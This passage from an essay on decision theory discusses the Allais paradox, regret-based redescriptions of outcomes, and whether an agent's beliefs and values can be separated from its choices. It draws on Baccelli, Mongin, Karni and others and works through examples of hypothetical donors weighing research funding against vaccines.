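|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and D over C, but no expected-utility maximiser does both. Balls 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so someone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

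Some defenders of the theory reply that getting nothing from ball 11 is worse after choosing B than after choosing D. Someone who chose B gave up a certain 100 million and will regret it, while someone who chose D would probably have got nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, B and D no longer match on ball 11, and the choices don't contradict the theory.

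Baccelli and Mongin think this redescription is too easy. It is incomplete, because a regretful person who chose A would also regret missing 500 million if one of the first ten balls came up. It also saves the axiom only by leaving it nothing to apply to, whereas a good explanation would use the axiom to derive the choices. It ignores the theories of regret and disappointment economists already have. When Baccelli and Mongin use those theories, they can keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. They have more success with Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, where the redescription changes the states as well as the outcomes.

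The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to keep the simple rule of expected utility and constrain the utility function. He allows that defining utility over material goods alone and changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. He adds that people who take these two approaches are engaged in different projects under the same name.

The two projects also differ on when two agents have the same preferences. If utility depends only on money, a person who chooses A and D follows a different rule from an expected-utility maximiser, though both may value money alike. If utility also depends on regret, both may be maximising expected utility but want different things.

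### Is there a fact about the split?

Realists hold that April really thinks the research is 10 per cent likely to work and June doesn't, however similar their choices are. One reason is that people rely on each other's beliefs. According to Grant and Karni, Karni argued in 1996 that a correct account of someone's beliefs makes their choices consistent with what they tell others. In Baccelli's version of Aumann's story, Mr Smith may be a surgeon, and his wife may use his opinion to decide whether to have the operation. Baccelli also points out that none of the many economic theorems about people who start with the same beliefs applies if nobody can identify beliefs.

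Karni and Schmeidler's method would separate April from June by asking each to rank outcomes and states together. To examine what such questions mean, Baccelli sorts them by the chances they involve. Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving her operation. If two lotteries both give her an even chance, he can choose between them as he would between ordinary bets. If both give her a 90 per cent chance, he has to consider what he would choose if he were more hopeful. But under the method he must also say whether he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "nothing and the operation has failed". Baccelli calls such comparisons "impossible choices", because Mr Smith would have to be certain of her survival under one option and of her death under the other, and nobody ever chooses in that position.

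He still accepts them because each outcome could happen, even if nobody could choose between the outcomes. This isn't true of Savage's redescribed acts. He claims that when the agent can't influence the events in question, any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind used only questions about what someone would choose if she held other beliefs. Baccelli reports a later proof, by Karni and Mongin, that the answers to such questions don't identify her beliefs uniquely. June's case suggests why: her answers under the supposition are another ranking of acts, which an observer can also reweight unless he is sure that she has really adopted the probabilities he asked her to suppose.

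Conventionalists say that we choose how to divide belief from value, much as we choose a unit of length. We could then agree to describe the donor as April, because her utility function doesn't vary with the state. Even this convention needs a prior decision about what to hold constant, as the example of the bettor paid in dollars or in yen shows. Karni also calls state-independent utility a convention, but he means it as a criticism. Baccelli, who describes the assumption as "a metaphysical commitment of sorts", rejects the defence that the convention is simple. He argues that an appeal to simplicity is most convincing when a theory needs an assumption that the evidence makes doubtful. Here no choice could count for or against the assumption, and much of economics doesn't need it.

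Zynda's example implies that preferences alone can't show even that a person's beliefs are probabilities, let alone which probabilities they are. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that we can't use these theorems to establish what beliefs and desires are or to justify the rule of maximising expected utility. A realist can agree, because even if June's choices don't determine her beliefs, we may still learn about them from what she says, what she has read and how she reasons.

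The most radical view is that there is no correct way to separate an agent's preferences from its beliefs. A commenter under *Utility vs Probability* concluded from a Bayesian statistics textbook that probability and cost functions form a single whole, which we can divide only arbitrarily. On the same forum, Wei Dai suggested that an agent's probabilities might measure how much it cares about what happens in each possible world. Nesov likewise holds that neither probability nor utility is more objective than the other. April gives the worlds where the research would work a weight of 0.1. June gives them 0.00001 × 10,000, which is also 0.1. If there is no fact beyond that product, the two women care about those worlds equally and have no further disagreement.

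This view is appealing if every possible world exists, because then there is no fact about which one is real that a probability could get right. Nesov notes that once we fix both an agent's preferences and its utilities, we can't choose its probabilities freely. He limits this point to agents whose way of deciding is already given. Probability is much more a separate subject for someone who knows something about the world but has only a vague idea of how to act in it.

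April and June are more like that person. If one in ten research programmes of this kind succeeded, April would find it normal and June would be astonished. This difference in surprise need not affect what either of them funds, and a measure of caring can't account for it. The split between belief and value therefore seems real for people, who can be surprised and can say what they expect. The case for it is much weaker when all we know about an agent is how it ranks acts.

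### The charge of value imperialism

A reader warned Armstrong of "value imperialism", which means treating other people's values as mistakes of fact. The reader thought that people who define rationality as rejecting false beliefs might be especially prone to it.

Suppose April is sure that saving humanity is worth 10 billion lives, and insists that Autumn really agrees. If April has seen only Autumn's grant, she can explain it by saying that Autumn also thinks the research is 10 per cent likely to work. Autumn then turns down the vaccine that would save 50 million lives and funds the asteroid scheme instead. April must now say that Autumn overrates the scheme and gives it more than a 0.5 per cent chance of working. If Autumn would turn down even a vaccine that saved 8 billion lives, April must say that Autumn puts the chance above 80 per cent. But Autumn says the chance is 0.1 per cent,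 and she refuses to bet money on the scheme at anything close to even odds.

April could still claim that Autumn is wrong about what the scheme would achieve. But as the example of reversed Paul showed, finding beliefs that fit would not be evidence that Autumn shares April's values. By this stage, April is protecting her own values from a counterexample, and the commenter's charge against her is fair.

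Autumn might value humanity's survival at 100 trillion lives because she expects that many people to live if humanity survives. April might also count every life equally but expect far fewer of them. We could ask April what survival would be worth if 100 trillion people were certain to follow. If she says 100 trillion lives, she and Autumn have the same values, and one of them is wrong about a fact. Treating that as a difference of values would be a mistake, and would end an argument that evidence might settle. In the original story, moral arguments changed Autumn's mind, so the two women differ in values. But we can't infer this from their choices if we treat "humanity survives" as a single outcome. We have to split it into separate outcomes according to how many people would live.

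Broome's rule lets interpreters impose their own values on an agent in a subtler way. Someone who sees no reason to care about people in the distant future could treat a future with 100 trillion people and one with 10 billion as the same outcome. Autumn's preference for the larger future would then look irrational, even if no one attributed a false belief to her. Baccelli and Mongin's narrower sense of "rational" avoids this problem because it requires only that her choices be consistent with one another.

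April's best response also depends on whether she and Autumn differ in their beliefs or their values. If Autumn is wrong about asteroids, April can show her the astronomical evidence, and Autumn should be glad to see it. If they value the future differently, the evidence won't help, but April can argue with her about ethics or offer to pay for part of the asteroid scheme if Autumn will pay for part of the vaccine.
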